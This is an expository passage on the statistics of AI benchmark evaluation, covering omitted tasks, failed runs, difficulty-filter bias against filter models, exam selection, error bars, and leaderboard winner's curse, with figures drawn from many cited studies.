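The table compares the versions of the benchmark that laboratories and evaluators have used. The range is the difference between a model's best and worst possible scores on all 500 tasks. The last column assumes that both models were tested on the same tasks.

| Evaluation | Tasks used | Tasks missing | Range of possible scores | Lead that cannot be reversed |
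|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 477 | 23 | 4.6 points | More than 4.8 points |
| Epoch AI | 484 | 16 | 3.2 points | More than 3.3 points |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 489 | 11 | 2.2 points | More than 2.2 points |
| Anthropic, later models | 500 | 0 | 0 | Any lead |

Many of the missing tasks could have been made to run. Epoch AI attributes typical failures to tests that need network access and to conflicting software versions. It also notes that Anthropic fixed the tasks it had once left out, and that the developers of SWE-bench have repaired many others. Whether a task is left out therefore depends partly on how much engineering work a laboratory is willing to do.

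Small omissions mattered more as scores rose. On Vals AI's SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, which had been archived by September 2026, Claude Opus 5 was first with 97.0%, followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro with 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 96.2%. Four tasks separated first place from third, so leaving out 23 tasks could have put the three models in any order.

A model that solved 485 of the 500 tasks would score 97.0% on the full benchmark. On a version with 477 tasks, it could score anywhere from 96.9%, if none of its 15 failures were among the 23 missing tasks, to 100%, if all of them were.

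### Runs that end without an answer

When one model's run fails, the evaluator has to decide whether to repeat it, count it as wrong or leave it out.

How failed responses were scored hardly mattered in the Iranian experiment. Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad found no clear answer in eight of 3,464 responses and marked all eight wrong. Scoring mattered much more for GLM-5, one of the models that Freyer and colleagues tested. They repeated failed requests up to ten times and stopped at the first valid answer, whether or not it was correct. GLM-5 scored 89.7% when they counted every initial failure as wrong, but 95.0% after the repeats. This 5.3-point rise is almost five times the largest change from removing the 108 flagged questions.

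Eleven of GLM-5's responses were still cut off after all the repeats, and Freyer and colleagues counted them as wrong. Leaving them out would have raised its score by another 0.8 points, but GLM-5 would then have been graded on fewer questions than models that answered everything.

Leaving out failed runs can do more harm with software agents, which sometimes work for a long time without submitting a solution. nilenso's *Reference Tables* analyse two models' runs on 730 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, the harder benchmark that OpenAI once recommended.

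| Model | Tasks solved | Runs with no submission | Score on all 730 tasks | Score on submitted runs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 319 | 12 | 43.7% | 44.4% |
| GPT-5 | 265 | 107 | 36.3% | 42.5% |

If an evaluator left out the runs with no submission, Claude Sonnet 4.5's lead over GPT-5 would fall from 7.4 points to 1.9. GPT-5 would benefit from failing to finish, because its denominator would shrink by 107 tasks, compared with only 12 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

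Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard scores each model out of all 730 tasks, so a run with no submission counts as a failure. This is the right choice when an agent uses all 250 allowed turns without finishing, because a user would have received no solution either. If a run ends because the evaluator's server crashed, the evaluator should repeat it, since the crash is not evidence about the model.

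## Whether choosing questions that models fail distorts the ranking

A difficulty filter is supposed to lower scores. It distorts the ranking if the filter models, whose answers decide which questions stay, lose more points than other equally good models. Some experiments have found large distortions, and others appear to have found almost none.

### Why a filter hits its own model hardest

In a hypothetical exam of 1,000 questions, the model used to filter questions has a 90% chance of getting each of 500 easier questions right and a 30% chance on each of 500 harder ones, so it averages 60%. It answers every question once, and the benchmark's builder keeps the ones it gets wrong. On average, this leaves 50 easier questions and 350 harder ones.

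By construction, the filter model's original answers to these 400 questions score zero. Some of its errors were just bad luck, though. If it answers again, it gets about 45 of the 50 and 105 of the 350 right, or 37.5%. A rival's score depends on which questions it finds hard:

| Model | All 1,000 questions | 400 kept questions |
|---|---|---|
| Filter model, answering again | 60% | 37.5% |
| Rival that finds the same 500 questions hard | 60% | 37.5% |
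| Rival that shares 400 of those 500 | 60% | 46.5% |
| Rival whose hard questions are unrelated | 60% | 60% |

All four models are equally good on the full exam. On the selected questions, the first rival's score falls as much as the filter model's, so the comparison between those two stays fair. The last model's score doesn't fall, so it appears to lead by 22.5 points.

The general rule is short. Let p be the filter model's chance of getting a question right and q a rival's chance, with averages P and Q over the whole exam. The rival's expected score on the kept questions is

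Q − Cov(p, q) / (1 − P)

The covariance, Cov(p, q), is large when the same questions are hard for both models, and zero when a question's difficulty for one is unrelated to its difficulty for the other. For the filter model, q equals p and the covariance is 0.09, so it loses 0.09/0.4 = 0.225, or 22.5 points. Difficulty that all models share lowers every model's score. The unfairness comes from weaknesses particular to the filter model, which lower its score and those of similar models.

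A ranking can also change for a legitimate reason. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) points out that two models can look tied on a benchmark full of easy questions and clearly different on a harder one. Suppose model A gets 95% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones right, while model B gets 85% and 50%. They tie on an exam with equal numbers of each, but B leads by 10 points on the hard half. Someone who needs a model for hard problems should prefer the result from the hard half.

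Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, worried about the incentives created by keeping only questions that a filter model fails. A new model can beat the filter model by making fewer errors or "by simply producing different errors", because the benchmark no longer includes the questions that would reveal those different errors. A developer could exploit this by avoiding the filter model's training data, so that the two models' mistakes overlap less. They also warned that filtering can remove whole skills that a task requires, if the filter model has already mastered them.

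### Eighteen filter models, one at a time

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports the most extensive experiment, which used each of 18 language models in turn as the filter on four datasets. MNLI and SNLI test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, while Cosmos QA and SocialIQA are multiple-choice tests of common sense. The models were tiny by current standards, with at most 1.5 billion parameters.

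The filter was an algorithm called AFLite, which works in rounds:

1. The filter model, partly trained on the task, turns each question into a list of numbers.
2. The algorithm trains many simple classifiers on random subsets of the training questions, using only those numbers.
3. It removes each test question that more than a set share of the classifiers get right, and does the same to the training questions.
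4. It repeats this until a round removes few questions.

Phang and colleagues then tested all 18 models on each filtered set, using separately trained copies. Stronger filter models generally produced harder tests. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test, but none scored above 45% after the strongest model had filtered it.

The ranking of the 18 models depended on which of them was used to filter the questions, even when Phang and colleagues excluded that model's own result. The ranking changed most on MNLI and SNLI. On the two common-sense tests, stronger models still tended to rank higher, though their order varied.

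Models used as filters also dropped several places in the ranking when tested on the questions chosen because they failed them. The only exception was the weakest model, which was already last and stayed there. The filter and the tested model were separately trained copies of the same base model, so the penalty also affects models closely related to the filter.

Phang and colleagues also suggest that the rankings may be unstable because a strong filter leaves mostly questions on which every model is close to guessing. On MNLI, which has three possible answers, guessing gives 33%, and the filtered scores bunched between 35% and 45%. With 18 models in a 10-point range, adjacent models are on average about 0.6 points apart, so a few lucky answers can move a model several places.

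When scores are close together, rankings can be unstable even if the questions haven't been filtered. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compares 21 language models as judges of other models' answers. On one benchmark, all 21 scored within 13.5 points of each other, and models next to each other in the ranking differed by less than a point on average. On another, the scores were spread over 60 points. The paper concludes that small differences in score produce large changes in rank where scores are compressed.

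However, guessing cannot easily explain why the filter models fell in the ranking. Luck should raise weak models about as often as it lowers strong ones, but Phang and colleagues never saw a model rise in the ranking on a test built from questions it had failed. The results therefore seem to reflect two separate problems, noise that affects every model and a penalty for the model used as the filter.

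Five people had labelled each test question in MNLI and SNLI, and the correct answer was the one that at least three of them chose. Phang and colleagues also found that the stronger the model used to filter the questions, the less these people agreed about those that remained. They could not tell whether the remaining questions were hard, ambiguous or wrongly labelled. If many were ambiguous or wrongly labelled, the filtered ranking partly reflects how often each model's answers match disputed labels.

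Some builders now check for this. *ARCH-B* (2026), a benchmark for models that read images, used four models to screen 2,200 computer-generated questions. Its builders then reviewed by hand the 1,013 that at most two models got right, because questions that every model misses may be "difficult, ambiguous, or invalid". *DRBENCHER* (Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian, 2026) used one model to filter out computer-generated research questions that it could solve, with or without tools. Human reviewers judged only 76% of the remaining question-and-answer pairs valid, even though a program had already checked the calculations. There is no comparable figure for the removed questions, so the filter may not be the cause.

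Phang and colleagues found similar signs in ANLI, a dataset for which people wrote questions to fool particular models, much as experts later did for Humanity's Last Exam. RoBERTa-Large was the target in two of the three rounds and scored markedly below chance on them, while most other models scored about at chance. This evidence is weaker because only two of the models they tested had been targets.

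### Leaving one filter model out

Huang and colleagues tested their own filter in 2026 and reached a much more favourable conclusion. For their benchmark about everyday life in Taiwan, they had kept the questions that at least one of seven filter models got wrong. To see whether this was unfair, they repeated the selection with six of the models and scored the seventh on the questions selected. They report results for six of the seven models. The last column shows each model's score on the published benchmark, whose questions it had helped to select.

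| Held-out model | All 2,665 questions | Score when held out | Average of the six filter models | Score as a filter model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large-675B | 83.9% | 75.4% | 54.7% | 74.6% |
| gemma-4-31B | 73.9% | 61.3% | 56.2% | 59.0% |
| Nemotron-Super-120B | 70.9% | 56.1% | 57.2% | 54.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 70.1% | 56.3% | 56.3% | 53.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 69.3% | 54.2% | 57.1% | 51.8% |
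| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.2% | 52.9% | 54.7% | 46.9% |

The four weaker models scored within 3 points of the filter models' average, and the two stronger ones scored above it. Huang and colleagues conclude that the selection causes almost no bias for mid-ranking models and that "the held-out ranking matches the full-set ranking everywhere".

The claim about the ranking is not quite right, because Nemotron-Super-120B leads Gemma-3-27B by 0.8 points on the full set but trails it by 0.2 points when each model is held out of the question selection. Neither gap means much, since the 0.8-point lead amounts to about 21 questions and the two held-out scores come from different selections, of 1,643 and 1,599 questions.

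The larger problem is that the test never ranks a held-out model against the individual filter models on the same questions, although the published figures are enough to do so. When Llama-3.3-70B was held out, the filter removed the 1,160 questions that the other six models all answered correctly. Each of the six therefore lost 1,160 right answers and no wrong ones, while Llama-3.3-70B lost 969 right answers and 191 wrong ones.

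| Model | All 2,665 questions | 1,505 questions chosen without Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large-675B | 83.9% | 71.5% |
| gemma-4-31B | 73.9% | 53.8% |
| Nemotron-Super-120B | 70.9% | 48.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 70.1% | 47.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 69.3% | 45.6% |
| **Llama-3.3-70B (held out)** | 66.2% | 52.9% |

Llama-3.3-70B ranks last of the seven models on the full set, but it beats three of the filter models by 4 to 7 points on the questions selected by the filter. By the same calculation, gpt-oss-120b rises from sixth to fourth and Gemma-3-27B from fifth to fourth when each is held out of the filter. The other three models in the table keep their places.

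A held-out model can therefore score close to the filter models' average even when the filtering is unfair. Gemma-3-27B exactly matched the average of the other six models when it was held out, but scored about 3.6 points below them on the full set. Bowman and Dahl described this effect, in which a held-out model gains from making errors that the filter models don't.

The published benchmark has the same bias on a smaller scale. Huang and colleagues also tested Qwen3.8-27B, which was not used to select the questions. It trailed gemma-4-31B by 1.9 points on the full set, but both scored 59.0% on the published questions. Huang and colleagues say the ranking survived "exactly". If Qwen3.8-27B had also answered all the removed questions correctly, its deficit would have grown to 3.0 points, because the same number of extra errors would be spread over fewer questions. Instead, it got about 51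 of the removed questions wrong, and dropping them erased gemma-4-31B's entire lead.

Comparisons between two models that weren't used to choose the questions are probably much more reliable. Huang and colleagues ranked 107 models on this benchmark and on their exam benchmark, which has no difficulty filter. Only a few of those models had been used to choose this benchmark's questions. The rank correlation was 0.97 overall and 0.89 among the 20 models that did best on the exams. The first figure is inflated by the wide range of ability among the models, but the second suggests that the filter doesn't greatly change the order of the leading models.

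### A filter that failed against the strongest models

A benchmark builder may also filter questions to prevent models from guessing the answer from the options alone. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) studied 11,990 four-option questions that Ukraine publishes to test candidates for appellate judgeships. Models can often guess the answers to these questions this way, perhaps because one option sounds more like real law than the others.

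Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the options, in eight random orders, and removed every question it answered correctly at least five times. On the remaining 8,128 questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 20.4% from the options alone, below the 25% expected from random guessing. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the selection, scored 51.5%.

Most of the other models no longer had much of a shortcut. Llama 3.1 8B still scored 29.2%, but almost entirely because it chose option A 92% of the time and A is correct more often than the other options. After Ovcharov corrected for such habits, GPT-5.6 kept an advantage of 26.5 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept 8.1, while the other ten held-out models had at most 1.5. Among five more models tested in November 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept an advantage of 24.0 points and GPT-5.4 kept 10.5. Ovcharov checked whether these models had memorised the public question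 bank and found no evidence that this explained their scores.

The filter had very different effects on two rankings. The table shows estimated scores on the whole bank for five of the 13 models in the main experiment. The estimates combine Ovcharov's results for kept and removed questions in their original proportions.

| Model | Options only, whole bank | Options only, kept questions | With the question, whole bank | With the question, kept questions |
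|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 60.3% | 51.5% | 95.9% | 95.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.2% | 32.0% | 79.3% | 74.0% |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5 (filter model)** | 39.6% | 20.4% | 64.9% | 57.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 38.8% | 25.7% | 72.5% | 66.8% |
| Nova Pro | 36.5% | 23.2% | 63.1% | 58.0% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked about third of the 13 models at guessing from the options alone, but last after filtering. When the models could see the questions, filtering moved it only from fourth to fifth, half a point behind Nova Pro. That gap is well within the margin of error, because the scores with the question visible come from samples of 400 kept and 200 removed questions.

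The filter therefore badly distorted the ranking for the ability it used to select questions, but barely changed the ranking for ordinary accuracy, measured with the question visible. GPT-5.6's lead over Claude Haiku 4.5 in ordinary accuracy still grew from about 31 points to 38. Some of that increase may be unfair, because the filter removed the questions that Claude Haiku 4.5 could guess and left many that GPT-5.6 could guess.

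Ovcharov notes that the result covers one question bank and one filter model, so other filters may transfer better. The format of the options may matter more than the filter. In LEXam, a set of Swiss law exams, the four-choice questions have options such as "i and iii", which refer to statements in the question. Without any filtering, GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8% on these items when the question was hidden.

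### A filter that should favour its own models

A benchmark builder can also keep the questions that filter models handle well. *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models refuse unethical medical requests in Japanese. To make sure that each request deserved a refusal, it kept only those that at least two of five filter models refused. Any bias from this rule would raise the scores of the filter models and related models.

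Liu and colleagues compared 15 models from the same five families as the filter models with three models from other families. The 15 averaged about 7.3 out of 10 for safety and the three averaged 6.2, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.30). Claude and GPT models scored well above the three models from other families, while Gemini and DeepSeek models scored below them. Claude Sonnet 4 was the only filter model they also tested in exactly the same version. It scored 9.06, lower than Claude Opus 4.1 at 9.36.

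This is weak evidence that the filter was fair. With only three outsiders, the comparison could easily miss a bias of half a point. The Claude and GPT families may also be safer, as Liu and colleagues argue, and the experiment cannot distinguish that from an advantage due to the filter. A better test would score the same models on the requests that the filter removed.

### Why the results differ

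Much of the disagreement comes from how closely the tested models resemble the filter model. Phang and colleagues saw the largest falls when the two shared a base model. Ovcharov measured how often each held-out model picked the same option as Claude Haiku 4.5 when the question was hidden. Ten of the 12 models agreed with Haiku between 42% and 53% of the time. GPT-5.6 agreed only 35% of the time and lost less from the filter than any of those ten. Across all 12 models, the correlation between agreement and loss was 0.89, but it fell to 0.58 without Llama 3.1 8B, which almost always answered A.

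The number of filter models also matters, but its effect depends on the filtering rule. The table extends the earlier hypothetical exam to seven filter models that each average 60% and whose hard questions are unrelated.

| Questions kept | Share of the exam kept | A filter model's new score | An unrelated rival's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those that a single filter model fails | 40% | 37.5% | 60% |
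| Those that at least one of seven fails | 97% | 59.6% | 60% |
| Those that all seven fail | 0.2% | 37.5% | 60% |

If a question is kept when any one of seven models fails it, the penalty almost disappears, because no single model has much effect on which questions are kept. If all seven must fail, every filter model suffers the full penalty. Huang and colleagues used the first rule, which helps explain why their filter did less damage than those in the 2021 experiment. Many of the same questions are hard for different real models, so their filter removed 36% of the questions, compared with 3% in this example, and had a larger effect on individual models.

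A majority rule has a different bias. ARCH-B's main review pool excluded questions that only one of the four screening models missed and included questions that only one got right. Both choices favour a model whose answers differ from those of the other three. A majority rule can therefore put the screening models in the wrong order relative to one another, which cannot happen under Huang and colleagues' rule.

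Stricter filters also increase the penalty. If the single filter model in the example had to fail a question four times instead of once, the builder would keep almost none of the questions that model finds easy, and the model's new score would be 30% instead of 37.5%. The unrelated rival would still score 60%. Strict filters leave few questions, too. MathArena's Apex set contains the 12 competition problems from 2025 that none of the leading models tested that August could solve. *Beyond Benchmarks* gives the best score in May 2026 as 80%, so the set was useful for showing progress. But each problem is worth more than 8 percentage points, so the set is a poor way to rank similar models.

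A filter distorts the ranking more when it lowers scores to near chance. On the filtered MNLI test, the best model scored at most 12 points above chance. The seven filter models in Huang and colleagues' benchmark scored between 47% and 75%, well above the 25% expected from guessing, so a few lucky answers could not reorder most of them.

Phang and colleagues advise benchmark builders not to use the filter models to measure a benchmark's difficulty, and suggest that combining several different filter models might reduce the penalty. Ovcharov recommends using filter models from different companies, even though this would leave fewer questions. Neither step makes a filter model's score comparable with that of a model that wasn't used as a filter. To compare the two, developers could also run both on the removed questions. For Qwen3.8-27B and gemma-4-31B, this would add 969 questions each and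 restore the 1.9-point gap that filtering had hidden.

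## Whether a complete exam is itself a fair sample

Using every question from an exam avoids the bias that comes from filtering questions, but somebody still has to choose the exam. A benchmark builder who wants a mathematics test can choose among many competitions, years, levels and languages. Before that, the examiners chose which questions to write. Probably the best argument against full inclusion is that it removes only the last choice, which questions to keep, and that the earlier choices may matter more.

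Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading machine learning and language processing conferences. They found that 38.2% took items from human exams or other existing sources, and 42.6% from earlier benchmarks. Convenience sampling, the use of data that is easy to obtain, supplied all the data for 12.3% of benchmarks and part of it for another 27.0%. Benchmark developers chose at least some items by stated criteria in 46.2% of cases, and at random in 17.1%. The review is inconsistent about two of these figures. In its recommendations, the 38.2% covers both exams and earlier benchmarks, and 27.0% is the total for convenience sampling.

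A builder who uses an exam because its papers are easy to download has a convenience sample, even if every question stays in. Bean and colleagues recommend defining the whole range of relevant tasks and then sampling from it, at random or from each part separately. They also prefer new questions to reused ones, because models may have trained on the reused questions and the builder has little control over what those questions measure. Anyone who reuses a dataset should explain each change and compare results on the old and new versions. For an exam with omitted questions, this would mean publishing the score on all the questions next to the score on those kept.

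Writing new questions gives benchmark builders back the control over question choice that full inclusion takes away. Bean and colleagues want builders to have that control so that a benchmark measures the right thing. Supporters of full inclusion worry that builders will misuse it, a concern that is more serious when the builder also sells one of the models being tested.

### Questions written to separate people

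AIME forbids calculators (*TeamTR*, 2026). Bean and colleagues point out that examiners choose the numbers in such problems to keep the arithmetic easy. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model can handle larger numbers, which language models have often struggled with. A model that can run code should have little trouble with them, so this limitation matters mostly for models tested without tools.

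Changing the numbers in exam questions can mean dropping some of the questions. *VAR-MATH* (2025) rewrote competition problems so that their numbers could vary, but could do this for only 49 of the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025.

Examiners also choose questions at a difficulty that suits the candidates. In Balunovic and colleagues' 2025 results for 12 leading models, scores ranged from 83.3% to 95.0% on AIME and from 58.1% to 90.0% on CMIMC, a harder competition run at Carnegie Mellon University. Even with all 30 problems included, AIME separated these models less well than CMIMC did.

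Even experts' views of which questions are hard may not apply to models. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, describes an analysis of 22 models on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to difficulty for the models. This agrees with the low correlations between students and models on the German medical exam, although the labels may also be inaccurate for people.

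Exams do not test for some weaknesses of language models. Small changes in a prompt can change a model's answers, so Bean and colleagues recommend asking the same question in several wordings, which an examiner has no reason to do.

### How much the choice of exam matters

Balunovic and colleagues tested the same models on four competitions with numerical answers, including the Brown University Math Olympiad (BRUMO). The table shows five of the 12 models.

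| Model | AIME | HMMT | BRUMO | CMIMC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.0% | 88.3% | 91.7% | 90.0% | 91.3% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 90.8% | 91.7% | 94.2% | 85.6% | 90.6% |
| Grok 4 | 90.8% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 83.1% | 90.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 91.7% | 90.0% | 95.8% | 75.6% | 88.3% |
| GLM 4.5 | 93.3% | 77.5% | 92.5% | 71.3% | 83.7% |

Three different models came first across the four competitions. GLM 4.5 came second of the 12 models on AIME but ninth on CMIMC. If the benchmark had left out CMIMC, GPT-5 would have dropped from first place to fourth, behind Grok 4, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Grok 4 Fast. Choosing which exams to include can therefore change a ranking as much as choosing questions within an exam.

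Balunovic and colleagues report rank correlations above 0.8 between AIME, HMMT and CMIMC, and infer that results from one competition carry over to similar ones. But among the 12 models in their main table, the correlations between these three competitions are only about 0.6 to 0.7. The higher correlations probably come from a larger set that includes weaker models, which are easy to tell apart from strong ones on any of these tests. One competition is therefore a poor guide to how the top models rank, though it may be enough to separate strong models from weak ones.

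The choice of exam year matters too. Balunovic and colleagues compared scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, using human results to adjust for difficulty. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 edition than their 2025 scores would predict, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40 points higher, probably because the models had trained on the 2024 problems. The gap was much smaller for HMMT, which is less well known. A benchmark builder who used every AIME 2024 problem would have avoided item selection bias but still published inflated scores.

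### A census of the paper, a sample of the skill

Whether a score on a complete exam needs error bars depends on the claim it supports. "This model scored 80% on this exam" has no sampling error, because the model attempted every question on the exam. "This model can solve 80% of problems like these" is about a much larger set of problems, including some that nobody has written yet, and the exam is only a sample of that set.

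NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is its accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. It advises evaluators to state which one they mean, because two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) had already proposed treating a benchmark's questions as draws from an unseen "super-population".

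A short exam gives an imprecise estimate of a model's skill. A single AIME paper has 15 problems, so each is worth 6.7 percentage points. For a model that scores 80%, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/15), or 10.3 points. A model that scored 93% on the same paper solved only two more problems.

Running the model more times reduces only part of this error. Suppose a model always solves 10 of the 15 problems, always fails one, and has a 50% chance on each of the other four. Its expected score is 80%.

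| Attempts at each problem | Standard error for these 15 problems | Standard error for problems of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 points | 10.3 points |
| 4 | 3.3 points | 8.6 points |
| 50 | 0.9 points | 7.9 points |

With 50 attempts per problem, a model's score on this exam is almost exact, but the estimate of its skill is hardly better than with four. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a paper on training language models, uses 50 attempts per problem on AIME and HMMT, and for this reason treats the problems rather than the attempts as the units in its significance tests.

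Balunovic and colleagues reported an average of 91.3% for GPT-5, with a margin of ±2.4 points. Their formula counts four attempts at each of 130 problems as 520 independent answers. This margin is too wide for a claim about those 130 problems, because it includes variation in difficulty between problems even though the set of problems is fixed. It is also too narrow for a claim about mathematical skill. That margin could be as large as ±4.9 points if GPT-5 gave much the same answers on every attempt. Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4 both scored less than one point below GPT-5.

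The standard formula for error bars also works badly on small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Position* that it makes error bars too small when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred questions. For example, if a model solves all 15 problems on a test, the formula gives a standard error of zero, but a model that could solve only 82% of such problems would still get full marks about one time in 20.

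Few benchmark papers deal with any of this. Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for such tests, reanalyses one public comparison of models and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks are not statistically significant. *Beyond Benchmarks*, from MathArena's team, is however more cautious about the team's proof competitions, which have 6 to 12 problems, and describes them as suitable for tracking the field's overall progress but too small to compare models reliably.

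### Many questions from one source

A longer exam gives a more precise estimate, but the gain is smaller if its questions resemble one another. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems with many versions generated from each template. With 100 problems from 100 templates, a model's score typically varied by 2.7 points from one draw to another. When the 100 problems came from only 10 templates, 10 from each, it varied by 9.2 points.

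Statisticians estimate this effect with a simple formula. If a test has m questions from each source, the variance of the score grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here ρ measures how much more alike a model's results are within a source than between sources. It is zero if the source makes no difference and one if all questions from a source give the same result. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 on GSM-Symbolic. It was only 0.037 on SWE-bench Verified, where the sources are software projects. Even so, 40 tasks, 20 from each of two projects, gave only about as much precision as 26 drawn at random from the whole benchmark.

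The same reasoning applies to exams, although Qiu did not measure them. The committee that sets an exam may favour certain topics or question styles, which would suit some models better than others. The table is based on the assumptions that questions from the same exam are as alike as tasks from the same software project, and that a model would solve 80% of all such questions.

| 120 questions from | Standard error at 80% accuracy |
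|---|---|
| 1 exam of 120 | 8.5 points |
| 4 exams of 30 | 5.3 points |
| 12 exams of 10 | 4.2 points |
| 120 unrelated sources | 3.7 points |

Under this assumption, four short exams would give a much better estimate than one long exam with the same number of questions in total. The real ρ could be higher or lower, and probably depends on how similar the exams are in subject and level.

Some of the variation between exams comes from their mix of topics, which a builder can control. Qiu also divided MATH-500, a set of competition problems, into 35 groups by subject and difficulty. Scores varied almost three times as much between draws that each took all the problems from 12 of the groups as between draws with a fixed mix. A builder who picks several exams should therefore make sure they together cover the intended subjects and difficulty levels.

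### Whether tests of the same ability agree

If two tests measure the same ability, they should rank models in a similar order. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, using 53 models and 56 benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by what their creators said they measured, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias. They dropped four that hardly separated the models and four whose rankings seemed to depend on whether models followed the answer format, and compared the rankings on the other 48.

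Tests of the same capability ranked models fairly similarly, but often no more similarly than tests of different capabilities did. Rankings on reasoning tests resembled rankings on knowledge tests about as much as they resembled rankings on other reasoning tests. The reasoning group included questions from the US law school admission test, and the knowledge group included MedQA's medical exam questions.

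This partly answers the objection to relying on one exam. If most capability tests rank models similarly, choosing a law exam instead of a medical one may not change the overall ranking much. But the open-weight models alone ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and that range probably inflates the agreement between tests, as it did for the mathematics competitions. The study therefore doesn't show that two exams would rank the best few models similarly. It also suggests that an exam's name is weak evidence of which ability it measures.

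Agreement was much worse among safety benchmarks. Two tests of bias, or two tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, often had a correlation near or below zero. Desai and colleagues caution that this may reflect the breadth of these concepts rather than bad tests, but they also found tests that seemed mislabeled. Accuracy on BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell, and a model could get this wrong through poor reasoning as well as prejudice.

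The way a benchmark marks answers also affected the rankings. Desai and colleagues compared tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal that used multiple choice, exact matching of written answers, or a language model as judge. A shared format predicted agreement between two tests about twice as strongly as a shared label such as "reasoning". Several multiple-choice exams might therefore agree partly because they are all multiple choice, and a benchmark builder could mistake that agreement for evidence that they measure the same skill.

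### Luck at the top of a leaderboard

Even if every model answers the same questions, the one in first place has probably had some luck. Suppose ten equally good models each have an 80% chance of solving any problem on a 30-problem exam. If their errors are independent, the top scorer will solve about 27 problems on average, or about 90%. That overstates its skill by about 10 points. Economists call this the winner's curse. The effect is smaller for real models because they tend to miss the same problems.

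In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much the chance selection of tasks inflates the winner's score on 14 benchmarks. For SWE-bench Verified, they used a February 2026 snapshot of 173 entries, each a model combined with the software that lets it work on code. They drew 268 tasks at random from the benchmark's 500, allowing repeats, and re-ranked all the entries. They did this 5,000 times, measured how far each draw's winner exceeded its own score on the full benchmark, and scaled the result to 500 tasks.

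Two entries, both using Claude 4.5 Opus, had tied for first place with 79.2%. Xu and colleagues lowered both scores to 78.3%. Each of the two leaders came first in about 30% of the repeated draws, and the third-placed entry came first in 26%. Thirteen entries were close enough to share the top tier. The record on this benchmark rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than the 0.9-point correction.

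Short tests needed larger corrections. On two benchmarks with 50 tasks each, Xu and colleagues lowered the leader's score by 3.1 and 3.9 points. They calculate that a benchmark needs about four times as many tasks to halve the overstatement in the leader's score. As a check, they chose the leader on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored it on the other half. The leader's score was too high by an average of 2.4 points before the correction and 0.7 after it.

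These corrections matter only if the claim is about skill. The two leaders on SWE-bench Verified solved more of its 500 tasks than any other entry, and a reader interested only in those tasks has no reason to lower their scores. Xu and colleagues used one published set of answers for each entry, so their corrections do not account for the luck of a good run. Their method also cannot detect whether a model had memorised the solutions, or correct for a benchmark whose tasks are unlike the ones a reader cares about.

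### Naming several exams in advance

A supporter of full inclusion can accept all of this, since the rule is meant only to stop a builder from choosing questions within an exam. The builder can still choose which exam to use, but can limit that freedom by naming several exams before testing any model and reporting the results of all of them. This reply is also a reconstruction.

Naming the exams in advance would prevent a developer from running all four mathematics competitions and reporting only the one its model won. Using several exams also makes the average more precise, as in the hypothetical table of 120 questions. The builder could follow the advice to sample at random by listing every suitable exam from a given period and drawing whole exams from the list. Each exam would remain complete, so its pass mark would still apply.

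MathArena has done something close to this. In 2025, Balunovic and colleagues published a calendar with seven competitions they already used and four they planned to add. *Beyond Benchmarks* lists one of those four, the Putnam Competition, as new in 2026, but not the other three. The team actively maintains only one of the original seven, Project Euler, a series of mathematical programming problems.

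The team retires competitions that no longer separate models. This is sensible for a platform that tracks progress, but it excludes whole exams because models do well on them, so an average over the remaining exams has the same bias as an average over questions filtered by difficulty. A builder could reduce this bias by announcing the retirement rule in advance, such as dropping any exam on which the best model scores above 95%, and by continuing to publish results for the retired exams.

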